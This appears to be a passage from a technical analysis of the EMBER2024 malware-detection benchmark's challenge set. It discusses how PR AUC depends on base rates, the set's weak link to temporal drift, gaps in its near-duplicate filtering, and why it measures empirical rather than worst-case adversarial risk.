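The drop in PR AUC from 0.997 to 0.572 exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because PR AUC falls when malware becomes rarer. With 94.48% detection and 1% false positives, about 99% of alarms on the ordinary test set are correct. If the detector did equally well on the challenge set, only about 66% of alarms would be correct, because there would be the same 3,030 false alarms but far fewer detections.

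Even so, the challenge files are harder. The new families make up an even smaller share of their test, yet the score there is much higher. The ordinary AUC, which doesn't depend on how common malware is, also falls from 99.7% on the ordinary test set to 95.4% on the challenge set.

The challenge set's files come from all 64 weeks of collection, and Raff and Kapoor found that only 605 of its 4,868 Windows files are newer than the training data, so it is not mainly a test of drift. Joyce and colleagues removed near-copies of challenge files from the training set only when both files came from the same week, so a detector may have trained on near-copies from other weeks.

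The challenge set measures empirical risk on malware that many other products initially missed. It is useful for comparing detectors on difficult files, but it doesn't estimate worst-case risk, because nobody altered the files to fool the detector under test or searched for the version most likely to evade it. A detector that misses 40% of the challenge set has an adversarial risk of at least 40% on those files, but its adversarial risk on ordinary malware could be higher or lower than 40%.

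The selection also leaves out the most successful evasive malware. A file could enter the challenge set only after several antivirus products had begun to detect it. If malware still evaded every product at the later scan, EMBER2024's labeling rules would count it as harmless.
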